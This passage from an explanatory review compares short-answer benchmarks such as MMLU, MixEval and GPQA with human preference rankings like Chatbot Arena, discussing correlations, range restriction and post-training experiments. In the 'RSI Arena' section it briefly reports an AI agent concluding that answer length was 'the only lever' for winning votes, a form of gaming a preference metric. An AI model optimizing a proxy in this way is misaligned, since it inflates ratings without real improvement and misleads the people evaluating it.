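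Two kinds of request didn't fit the pattern. Ratings for language assistance, such as help with grammar and word choice, and for open question answering were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. The question-answering result surprised the researchers, because several of their benchmarks consist of questions and answers.

The correlations were mostly negative for safety and for prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, meaning that the Llama models with higher benchmark scores did worse with the annotators. Anyone who used MMLU to choose the safest of the four Llama models would probably have chosen badly. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety benchmarks are poor. They cite *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) for the second possibility. *Safetywashing* found that around half of AI safety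 benchmarks largely track general ability, while measures of sycophancy and weaponization risk had significant negative correlations with it.

### What four models can show

The researchers also tried to predict the human scores from the benchmark scores. For each kind of request, they fitted a weighted sum of the benchmark scores to the human scores of three models, then used it to predict the human score of the fourth. They repeated this with each model left out in turn.

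With about 150 weights and only three models to fit, endlessly many formulas match the data perfectly. The usual solution is to take the one with the smallest weights, and its predictions have a simple interpretation. Let $x_i$ be the list of model $i$'s benchmark scores and $y_i$ its human score. If the fourth model is the one left out, its predicted human score is

$$\hat y_4 = c_1 y_1 + c_2 y_2 + c_3 y_3$$

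where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the numbers that bring $c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + c_3 x_3$ as close as possible to $x_4$. In other words, the method imitates the missing model's benchmark scores with a blend of the other three, and then applies the same blend to their human scores. If the 13-billion model's benchmark scores look like an even mix of the 7-billion and 34-billion models' scores, the prediction is that people will rate it halfway between those two.

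Most predictions came close to the real ratings, as one would expect for any family of models whose abilities grow smoothly with size. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

The correlations have the same weakness. If two sets of scores for four models are unrelated and normally distributed, every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction therefore occurs 10% of the time by chance, and a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Rank correlation is even weaker evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated rankings are identical or exact opposites one time in twelve. Even a perfect rank correlation is therefore not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

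The number of correlations doesn't make up for this, because all 8,800 come from the same four models. If the largest model is best at nearly everything and the smallest is worst, almost every pair of scores will rise together. Using four models also limits the table of Pearson correlations to three dimensions, because a correlation uses each model's distance from the average of the four, and only three of those distances are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three dimensions account for the whole table and read this as a sign of structure in the models' abilities, but no set of four models could have produced more than three.

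The main problem with the Llama 2 study is that its four models differ mostly in size, which more annotators wouldn't have fixed. The study is decent evidence that benchmarks and human judgments will both show a difference when one chat model is ten times as large as another from the same family. But buyers more often have to choose between models of similar strength from different developers. The study has no pair like Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-7B, which had very different post-training but nearly equal MMLU scores.

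### One ability behind many scores

A broader argument, based on far more models, is that scores on AI benchmarks rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed similarly that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. If one broad ability lies behind most of what a model does, almost any reasonable test will measure it, even one that ignores clarity and completeness.

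Researchers measure the strength of this pattern by asking how much of the variation in scores a single number per model can capture. They first rescale the $k$ benchmarks so that each has a variance of 1, and then look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, that sum would capture a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

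of the total variance. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81%. If the benchmarks were unrelated it would be 8%. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variation that is peculiar to each test.

A single general factor accounts for a large share of the variance in language models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests and found that this factor accounts for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% typical of tests on people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, were positive, with an average of 0.82.

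*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one scale of ability, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch also uses the method for its regularly updated Capabilities Index.

The most useful evidence on whether benchmark scores carry over to real work comes from Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*. Zhu analyzed the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks. One model can appear several times under different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as the professional tasks in GDPval, or multi-step tasks with software tools. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks, and this average explained 77% of the variance between models.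 A more elaborate prediction with three factors explained 81%.

That is impressive for such a crude index, but the 11 benchmarks always included the other three work tests, which probably helped. Release timing and scale alone explained 46%. The typical error was just under half a standard deviation of the models' scores, which is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models but large compared with the gap between close rivals.

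Researchers disagree about how many distinct abilities language models have. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three across 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and basic text prediction. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. As Zhu points out, the count depends as much on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors as on the data. Even where one factor is enough, scores on some tests correlate more strongly than that factor predicts. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds this for MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, and attributes it to MMLU's science and mathematics questions.

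A more serious objection is that the samples mix old models with new ones. Krakauer notes that later models are better at everything than early ones, which alone pushes correlations up. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a time trend to each benchmark and kept only how far each model was above or below it. In a set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the leading component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's adjustment for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 points. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model scale instead, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

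The general factor is weaker after these corrections but still there, and the corrected figures are the ones that matter to someone choosing among models released in the same few months. The factor may be weaker still among recent models. Krakauer found a share of only 64% on four benchmarks among models from September 2024 onwards, but that group included only four models.

The tests in these studies are also rather alike, which Ilić and Gignac think may have inflated their own result. Almost all the tests have answers that a program can check. A strong common factor therefore shows that models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, but not that people who asked for a story or some advice would prefer the same models.

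Direct comparisons with Arena are less consistent. *Project MPG* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and Arena. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) compared the Arena ratings of 17 models with their scores on translated versions of ARC and found Pearson correlations from 0.60 in Czech to 0.78 in Portuguese. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports lower rank correlations on nine models, with 0.56 for MMLU and −0.15 for the average score on a popular leaderboard of classic benchmarks. With nine models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so neither of these last two figures is strong evidence.

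### Choosing better short-answer questions

Ni and colleagues thought the main problem with existing benchmarks was their choice of questions. They tested this with MixEval, which reuses old short-answer questions in proportions that match what people want to know.

To build MixEval, researchers trained a version of Vicuna to find user questions and requests in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It found about 2 million. GPT-4 Turbo then removed false hits and anything that involved images or other media. For each remaining query, a program searched a pool of 18 benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, for the question closest in meaning. For example, a web query about a historical event might be matched with a trivia question on the same event, along with its official answer. The matched questions make up the benchmark.

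The finished test has 4,000 questions, of which 31% come from TriviaQA (a trivia test without answer options), 21% from MMLU and 7% from HellaSwag. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads each model's response and either identifies the chosen option or checks the free-form answer against the official one, which is simpler than judging an essay.

A second version, MixEval-Hard, contains 1,000 of the most difficult questions. A question counts as difficult if many models miss it, and misses by strong models count for more. The selection keeps the mix of topics close to that of the full test.

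Ni and colleagues reported rank correlations with Arena of 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard. Few ordinary benchmarks came close. GSM8K reached 0.78, ARC's Easy Set 0.58, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, 0.37. The researchers also built a mixture with the same share of questions from each benchmark as MixEval, but chosen at random. It did clearly worse, so matching questions to individual web queries seems to matter, as well as the mix of sources.

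MixEval-Hard provides the best single result in favor of short-answer benchmarks. It uses short answers throughout, yet in early 2024 it ranked chat models in almost the same order as Arena's voters did. It also suggests that much of the trouble with older tests is that their questions are too easy. Among the ten models with the highest Arena ratings in the paper's results, the rank correlation with Arena is about 0.66 for MixEval and 0.92 for MixEval-Hard. Rank correlation normally drops somewhat within a group of similar models, but it barely dropped with the harder questions.

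Even so, MixEval missed some large differences between individual models. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored 79.7% on MixEval, and they scored 42.8% and 43.0% respectively on MixEval-Hard. On Arena, Haiku led by 76 points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of votes between the two.

Ni and colleagues drew a further conclusion that their data don't support. They tested the base versions of their chat models and found a correlation of 0.95 between base and chat scores. They inferred that abilities acquired before post-training may matter more to human preferences than what post-training adds. But both sets of scores come from MixEval, and no voter compared the base models with the chat models. A simpler reading is that post-training does little to change how models rank on MixEval, which is close to Zheng and colleagues' complaint about MMLU.

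### MixEval a year later

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared MixEval-Hard and several rival tests with Arena's April 2025 rankings, using 23 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They mainly used Arena's style-controlled rankings, which statistically remove the effects of length and formatting.

| Test | How it grades | API cost per model | Rank correlation, style-controlled | Rank correlation, ordinary ranking |
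|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | compares with known answers | $0.10 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| AlpacaEval | LLM judge | $10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | $20 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| IFEval | program checks the instructions | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |

MixEval-Hard's correlation had fallen from 0.96 to 0.82 with the style-controlled ranking, or to 0.73 with the ordinary ranking. Some models with the same MixEval-Hard score were far apart in the style-controlled ranking. Llama 3.1 70B and an early version of GPT-4o both scored 62.2%, but GPT-4o ranked 17th and Llama ranked 56th. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest score but ranked 22nd.

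Liu and colleagues found that all the tests of this kind they examined agreed with Arena less well than their makers had originally reported. AlpacaEval, which has an LLM judge compare free responses, was among those that fell most, so the drop doesn't count only against short answers. The researchers think the likely reason is that the newer, stronger models are harder to tell apart. They also caution that Arena isn't a true gold standard, because its data collection is opaque and may be biased. MixEval-Hard agrees better with Arena's style-controlled ranking than with the ordinary one, as expected of a test that gives no credit for presentation.

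A correlation of 0.82 for ten cents is still a bargain for a developer who wants to discard weak versions of a model early, but it is too low to help much in choosing between two leading models.

IFEval did better and costs nothing in API fees. It gives models instructions that a program can verify, mostly about the format of the response, so it needs no judge. Its correlation with the style-controlled ranking was 0.92, and averaging each model's ranks on IFEval and MixEval-Hard gave a slightly lower 0.90. A cheap, objective test can therefore follow Arena closely, but IFEval, which did so best in this comparison, requires the model to write a full response.

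## When benchmark rankings and open-ended rankings disagree

The four Llama 2 chat models differed mainly in size, and most benchmarks ranked them much as people did. Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-7B had nearly equal MMLU scores but different post-training, and GPT-4 scored Vicuna's answers much higher. These cases suggest that benchmark and open-ended rankings agree on models of very different size but disagree on models of similar ability with different post-training.

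Disagreement between benchmark rankings and open-ended rankings could have two causes. Correlations between any two tests fall for statistical reasons when the models are similar. Post-training could also improve a model's free writing without improving its short answers, or the reverse, and only this would mean that the benchmarks miss something.

### Why correlations fall among similar models

The correlation between two measures depends on how much of their variation is shared. When the models in a comparison are close in ability, the shared variation shrinks while the rest stays the same, so the correlation drops. Statisticians call this range restriction.

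To see how large the effect is, let $x$ be a model's benchmark score and $y$ its preference rating, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across a wide range of models. If their correlation is $r$ and the relationship is a straight line, then

$$y = r x + e$$

where $e$ is the part of the rating that the benchmark score doesn't predict. Its variance is $1 - r^2$. Now keep only models with similar benchmark scores, so that the standard deviation of $x$ is $u$ instead of 1. The predictable part of $y$ now has a variance of only $r^2u^2$, but $e$ still has a variance of $1 - r^2$. The correlation in the narrower group is therefore

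$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.3$, this gives $0.27 / 0.513 \approx 0.53$. With the same $u$, a correlation of 0.7 would drop to 0.28.

In this example, an extra point on the benchmark still goes with the same rise in rating, and the typical prediction error is unchanged. A correlation of 0.5 among leading models is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark fails to measure something about them. The benchmark is still less useful to buyers choosing among these models, because the typical error is large compared with the differences between them.

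Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch cautions that mixing old and new models raises these figures, the same problem that Krakauer noted with the general factor. For example, the results for METR's time horizons, a measure based on long software tasks, range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

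Benchmarks may also measure the strongest models less precisely, which the formula doesn't account for. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated how much information the questions in five benchmarks provide about models at each level of ability. In all five, the questions were most informative about models somewhere below the top tenth and least informative about the very best. Among 20 models of similar ability, accuracy on a set of chess puzzles had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with estimated general capability.

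### Different training data for the same base models

Experiments that start from one base model avoid part of this problem, because any large difference between the finished models must come from post-training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to fine-tune a large model on a single graphics processor by compressing its weights to 4 bits. The method needed so little memory that the team could train more than 1,000 models, including LLaMA models of four sizes trained on eight datasets of instructions and answers. They used no reinforcement learning, so that differences in training method wouldn't affect the comparison.

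To test free writing, the researchers gave the models 80 varied prompts written by the makers of Vicuna. GPT-4 compared each answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt and scored both out of ten. It did this with the answers in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. A model's overall score is its total as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

Of the datasets, OASST1, Alpaca and FLAN v2 show the pattern best. OASST1 is a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, and Guanaco is the researchers' name for LLaMA trained on it. Alpaca contains the same short machine-written answers used for the Alpaca models in Zheng and colleagues' table. FLAN v2 is a huge collection of older language-processing tasks written as instructions.

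| Training data | Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 (Guanaco) | MMLU | 36.6 | 46.4 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| OASST1 (Guanaco) | Vicuna prompts | 87.0% | 90.4% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Alpaca | MMLU | 38.8 | 47.8 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Alpaca | Vicuna prompts | 64.4% | 69.4% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| FLAN v2 | MMLU | 44.5 | 51.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| FLAN v2 | Vicuna prompts | 44.8% | 47.0% | 38.0% | 48.4% |

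At 65 billion parameters, the FLAN v2 model beats Guanaco by 1.7 points on MMLU. On the Vicuna prompts, however, it gets less than half of ChatGPT's score, while Guanaco almost matches ChatGPT. At every size, FLAN v2 has the highest MMLU score of the three and the lowest score on open-ended prompts.

Guanaco's scores on MMLU and the Vicuna prompts both rise with model size, as the compromise predicts. But the two rankings can still disagree when models of different sizes are trained on different data. The largest FLAN v2 model scores 27 points higher than Guanaco-7B on MMLU and 39 points lower on the Vicuna prompts. Across all 17 models with both scores, the rank correlation is only 0.10. A narrow range of MMLU scores can't explain this, since they run from 33 to 64.

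Much of this disagreement comes from FLAN v2. Without the four models trained on it, the rank correlation rises to 0.56. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, where all eight datasets have both scores, the correlation is 0.14 with FLAN v2 and 0.71 without it. FLAN v2 is an extreme case, because few developers would use it alone to train a chat model. Dettmers and colleagues think a model's score probably depends on how similar its training data are to the test. FLAN v2 resembles MMLU but not the chatbot prompts.

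The open-ended scores also depend on GPT-4's preferences. As a check, the researchers had people compare eight systems, none of them a FLAN v2 model, on the same prompts. The rank correlation between the human and GPT-4 rankings was 0.55, which the researchers call moderate agreement. Agreement on individual prompts was weaker, and people didn't agree very well with one another either.

Guanaco-7B came third with the human raters and last with GPT-4. The human ratings put it only 13 Elo points behind Guanaco-65B, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 52% for the larger model. On MMLU, the two are 26 percentage points apart. In this case, the open-ended test makes the two models look more alike than MMLU does, possibly because a small model can answer many of its prompts well.

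### When the benchmark winner loses

*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) uses training data closer to what a developer might use. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned two MosaicML base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They trained one version of each on an Instruct dataset of between 56,000 and 60,000 examples, mostly with answers shorter than a paragraph. They trained another version on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, many from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, with answers of several paragraphs.

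The Instruct versions did better than the LIMA versions on a suite of 34 traditional benchmarks, including MMLU. The gap at 30 billion parameters was largest in reading comprehension, which the Instruct data for that model cover heavily. In the open-ended comparison, GPT-4 chose between the two versions' answers to 300 prompts from LIMA's test set. It preferred the LIMA version of MPT 60.7% of the time at 30 billion parameters and 54.7% of the time at 7 billion.

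MPT-30B did as well on the benchmarks after training on 1,000 random Instruct examples as after training on all 56,200. In open-ended writing, LIMA beat the version trained on 1,000 Instruct examples 79.5% of the time, so the number of examples didn't cause the disagreement.

One objection is that the test prompts come from the same source as LIMA's training data. Jha and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from the Instruct test set, and GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models. A harder objection to answer is that LIMA's responses tend to be longer and to use bullet points, both of which GPT-4 is known to favor. The researchers didn't analyze length. They also trained each version only once, so they couldn't estimate how much the results vary between runs.

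Models trained on the LIMA examples plus 1,000 to 5,000 Instruct examples did well on both kinds of test. Their benchmark averages came very close to those of the full Instruct models. In free writing, GPT-4 preferred them to the LIMA models 65.1% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 46.7% at 30 billion. A developer who includes both kinds of data can therefore get both skills with little trade-off, and rankings of such models should disagree less than these experiments suggest.

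Later experiments also changed open-ended scores by changing only post-training. *Arena Learning* (2024) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 8.2% to 34.2% over several rounds of training on simulated chatbot contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in their share of training data from Chatbot Arena. On 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, the version without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version with a moderate share won 42.7%, and the one with the largest share won 49.9%. MMLU scores showed no matching gain. The paper treats this as a sign of overfitting to Arena, but it also means that MMLU didn't detect a change that more than doubled the win rate.

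### Ten assistants from one base model

The closest recent test is *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), which examined whether AI agents can turn a base model into a useful assistant on their own. Every agent started from the same base model, so the study also shows how benchmark and human rankings compare when only post-training differs.

The agents were ten models from different companies, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3. Each received NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B Base, 1,000 GPU-hours, and $300 for calls to its own model. Most had six days, though two joined about two days late. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code. They knew that people and hidden tests would evaluate the results, but they had no particular benchmark to aim for. All ten used public instruction data, and six then added preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the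 better of two answers.

Huang and colleagues ran the finished models on 20 benchmarks, four of them about safety. Visitors to an AI conference and to a website also compared the models blind, as on Chatbot Arena. After removing votes cast too quickly and comparisons that involved web search, the researchers had 795 votes. They used NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model, which they call NVIDIA Instruct, as a reference.

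To put different benchmarks on one scale, they measured how far each model had moved from the base model toward NVIDIA Instruct on each benchmark:

$$g = 100 \times \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score on the benchmark, $s_0$ is the base model's and $s_1$ is NVIDIA Instruct's. A model that scores the same as the base model gets 0, and one that matches NVIDIA Instruct gets 100. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the base model scored 34.2%, NVIDIA Instruct scored 64.3% and the model that GPT-6 Astra trained scored 69.0%, which gives the model Astra trained a value of 116. A model's overall progress is its median value over the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct beats the base model by more than 10 points.

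In the table below, AIME is a mathematics competition for US high school students, and WildBench uses the WB-Score. The last two columns show the preference ratings without and then with style control.

| Agent that trained the model | Progress | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2026 | WildBench | Rating | Rating with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 69.0 | 20.0 | −7.4 | 1161 | 1095 |
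| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 66.7 | 6.7 | −13.7 | 1064 | 1024 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 61.5 | 11.2 | −13.4 | 1043 | 1038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 54.8 | 0.0 | −16.3 | 992 | 1025 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 59.2 | 6.7 | −14.9 | 983 | 1002 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 65.3 | 10.4 | −17.5 | 967 | 981 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 60.6 | 0.0 | −26.9 | 962 | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 59.8 | 0.0 | −24.5 | 936 | 934 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 70.9 | 66.7 | −28.7 | 913 | 938 |
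| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 57.9 | 10.0 | −27.2 | 796 | 887 |
| NVIDIA Instruct (reference) | 100% | 64.3 | 21.7 | −3.7 | 1182 | 1094 |

Overall progress and the ordinary ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 across the ten agents' models. Among single benchmarks, WildBench had the highest correlation, at 0.95, and Arena-Hard reached 0.85. Both use an LLM to judge free responses. AIME had almost no correlation, at 0.10, and another mathematics competition had a correlation of −0.30.

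Multiple-choice tests gave mixed results. GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, reached 0.77, which is better than overall progress. The published MMLU-Pro scores give only about 0.26.

The correlation for MMLU-Pro is low largely because of Muse Spark's model, which had the highest MMLU-Pro score but ranked ninth with voters. Without that model, the correlation is 0.60. Muse Spark had trained it on long chains of reasoning, which helped with mathematics. In conversation, the reasoning sometimes used up all the space for an answer, and in 8.6% of cases the site had to ask the model for a final reply. A person would notice this quickly, but it barely lowered the MMLU-Pro score.

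GPQA's high correlation also has an unusual cause. The test requires a last line in the form "Answer: X", which two models usually left out. Step 5 Preview's model omitted it from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below what guessing would give. Muse Spark's model omitted it from 1,335 and scored 10.3%. Voters also ranked these two models near the bottom, though not because of the missing line. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.64.

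The correlation of 0.73 is also weaker evidence about short-answer benchmarks than it appears, because three of the 12 benchmarks behind it, including WildBench and Arena-Hard, use an LLM to judge free responses. Recalculating progress without those three lowers the correlation to about 0.53. A fourth, IFBench, uses a program to check whether a written response follows instructions. Excluding it too lowers the correlation to about 0.26, although a median over so few benchmarks is unstable.

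Voters saw a wide range of quality among these models. The models' ordinary ratings span 365 points, enough for the top model to win about 89% of votes against the bottom one, so restricted range can't fully explain the disagreement. A small gap on a benchmark may hide a large difference in voter preference. MiniMax's and DeepSeek's models were 1.3 points apart on MMLU-Pro, yet the ratings imply that voters would prefer MiniMax's about three times in four, or two times in three with style control.

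### Length, style and chance

Voters usually chose the longer answer, which won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. A model's median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its rating, slightly higher than the correlation between benchmark progress and rating. DeepSeek's model, which came last, had a median answer length of just 61 tokens.

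Style control narrowed the spread of ratings from 365 to 208 points. It raised DeepSeek's model by 91 points and lowered Astra's by 66, putting Astra's model level with NVIDIA Instruct. But the correlation between benchmark progress and ratings stayed almost the same, at 0.72. The measured differences in length and formatting therefore affect the gaps between the models' ratings but don't explain why the two rankings disagree. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two evaluations measure different things. Most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format, while people judged whole answers to their own questions and preferred complete, detailed ones.

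With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The correlations for overall progress and WildBench exceed that threshold, but MMLU-Pro's 0.26 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The 95% intervals for the human ratings often extend about 50 points on either side, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change. Each agent also trained only one model from one base, so a second run might not give the same pattern.

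### A second round with users' votes

In the study's second stage, each agent received its model's conversations and the votes. It then had three days, 500 more hours of computing time and $150 to improve the model. Huang and colleagues reran the benchmarks and collected 1,096 usable votes on a new voting site. NVIDIA Instruct appeared unchanged on both sites, so the researchers could measure each model's gain by how much closer its style-controlled rating came to NVIDIA Instruct's.

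Eight of the ten models moved closer, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 points. The changes in the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero.

DeepSeek's model gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. MiniMax's model gained 68 rating points, but its benchmark progress fell by 18 points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could read. On GPQA, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, up from 80 in the first stage, so anyone following only the GPQA scores would have thought the model had become much worse.

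Ratings could improve without longer answers, although one agent decided that length was "the only lever". Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. Astra's model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct while its median answer fell from 519 to 305 tokens.

The lack of correlation between the changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because most benchmark scores hardly moved, so noise could easily hide a relationship. The scores after the second stage are more informative. Progress now had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the style-controlled ratings and 0.19 with the ordinary ones. MMLU-Pro's correlation with the ordinary ratings fell to about −0.08, while WildBench's was still 0.79.

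### Models from different developers

Comparisons between released chat models are harder to interpret because the models differ in both size and post-training. In groups with a wide range of ability, benchmark and open-ended rankings mostly agree fairly well. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. It covers 116 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.3. For the 32 models that also had GPQA Diamond scores, the correlation between those scores and the vote-based ratings was 0.75. Adjusting the ratings for style didn't bring them closer to the benchmark. The correlation was 0.74 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.66 after also adjusting for length and language.

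*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) found a correlation of 0.86 between exam scores and human preferences for answers in Estonian. For scores on a test of word definitions, the correlation was 0.80. The models it tested ranged from Gemma 2 9B, which people rated lowest, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

GPQA doesn't always match user ratings as closely as it did on the French site. *From Benchmarks to Skills* compared benchmark scores with Arena ratings for 13 models and found that the ratings correlated strongly with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only weakly with scores on GPQA. The paper attributes such weak correlations to Arena's prompts, which rarely require the skills being tested, rather than to voters' inability to recognize those skills.

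Some studies report Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. If two rankings agree on 80% of pairs, tau is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

For small groups of recent models, agreement can be much lower. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked models on multi-turn conversations in European languages. For the five models with the necessary scores, tau was 0.60 with Arena's ranking and 0.40 with GPQA Diamond. It was 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, and 0 with BrowseComp, which tests web research. Five models make only ten pairs, so changing the order of one pair is enough to move tau from 0.60 to 0.40.

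The conversation ranking was closer to Arena than to the knowledge tests, as critics of short answers would expect. But votes can also be a poor guide to a skill that has checkable results. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. For predictions about real changes, Arena's text leaderboard correctly ordered only 60% of the 55 pairs among 11 models (a tau of about 0.2), while sorting the models by price correctly ordered 67%.

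Open-ended rankings may disagree with each other as much as they do with benchmarks. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having an LLM judge compare their free responses with those of a fixed opponent, and repeated this with many opponents. The rankings had an average tau of 0.48 with Arena's, so they disagreed with it on about a quarter of model pairs. If a short-answer benchmark matches Arena no better than that, its format may not be the cause of the disagreement.

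Many of these figures are unreliable because the samples are small. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between MMLU and one agent-safety measure was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 when the sample grew to twenty. Other correlations based on about ten models, including those in *RSI Arena*, could change as much.

The broader pattern may depend on what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general dimension captures about half of the variance in recent benchmark scores. A much weaker second dimension, only borderline significant, separates models that are good at long computer tasks from those that are better at images and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models are at the computer-task end, and GPT-5 and versions of GPT-4o are at the other.

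Epoch AI suggests that the general dimension may reflect one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or separate abilities that developers all improve because customers want them all. The second dimension is slight evidence for separate abilities, since it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. *LIMIT* also fits that explanation, because its models did well on both kinds of test only after training on both kinds of data. If the abilities are separate, short-answer benchmarks can rank released models fairly well while missing the effects of any post-training that targets only conversation.

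Preference ratings can also understate differences between closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Arena's scores put the odds between sibling models, such as two versions from the same company, too close to even. The error was small in votes from 2024, at about 9% on the log-odds scale. If the ratings implied that a new version would win 64% of votes against the old one, the true figure would be about 65%.

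## Choosing an answer, scoring an answer and writing one

MMLU and Chatbot Arena differ in both subject matter and format, so either could be the reason when they rank models differently. Several groups have therefore kept the questions the same and changed only how a model answers them or how a program reads the answer. Subject matter can't explain any change in ranking that results.

### Reading probabilities or reading text

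Label scoring and sequence scoring use only a model's probabilities, not its written response. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, checked how often these methods select the option that the model names in a written response. They tested five base models and five chat models on MMLU, without solved examples in the prompt. All ten models are old, but they show how the choice of method can affect the result. The table shows results for one of the base models, LLaMA-2-7B, and all five chat models. Agreement is the share of questions on which a method selected the same option as the written response.

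| Model | Agreement, label | Agreement, sequence | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, label | Accuracy, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (base) | 69.3% | 26.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 41.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 29.8% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 81.4% | 53.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.2% | 56.1% | 47.2% | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 76.2% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
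| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5% | 71.6% | 55.5% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

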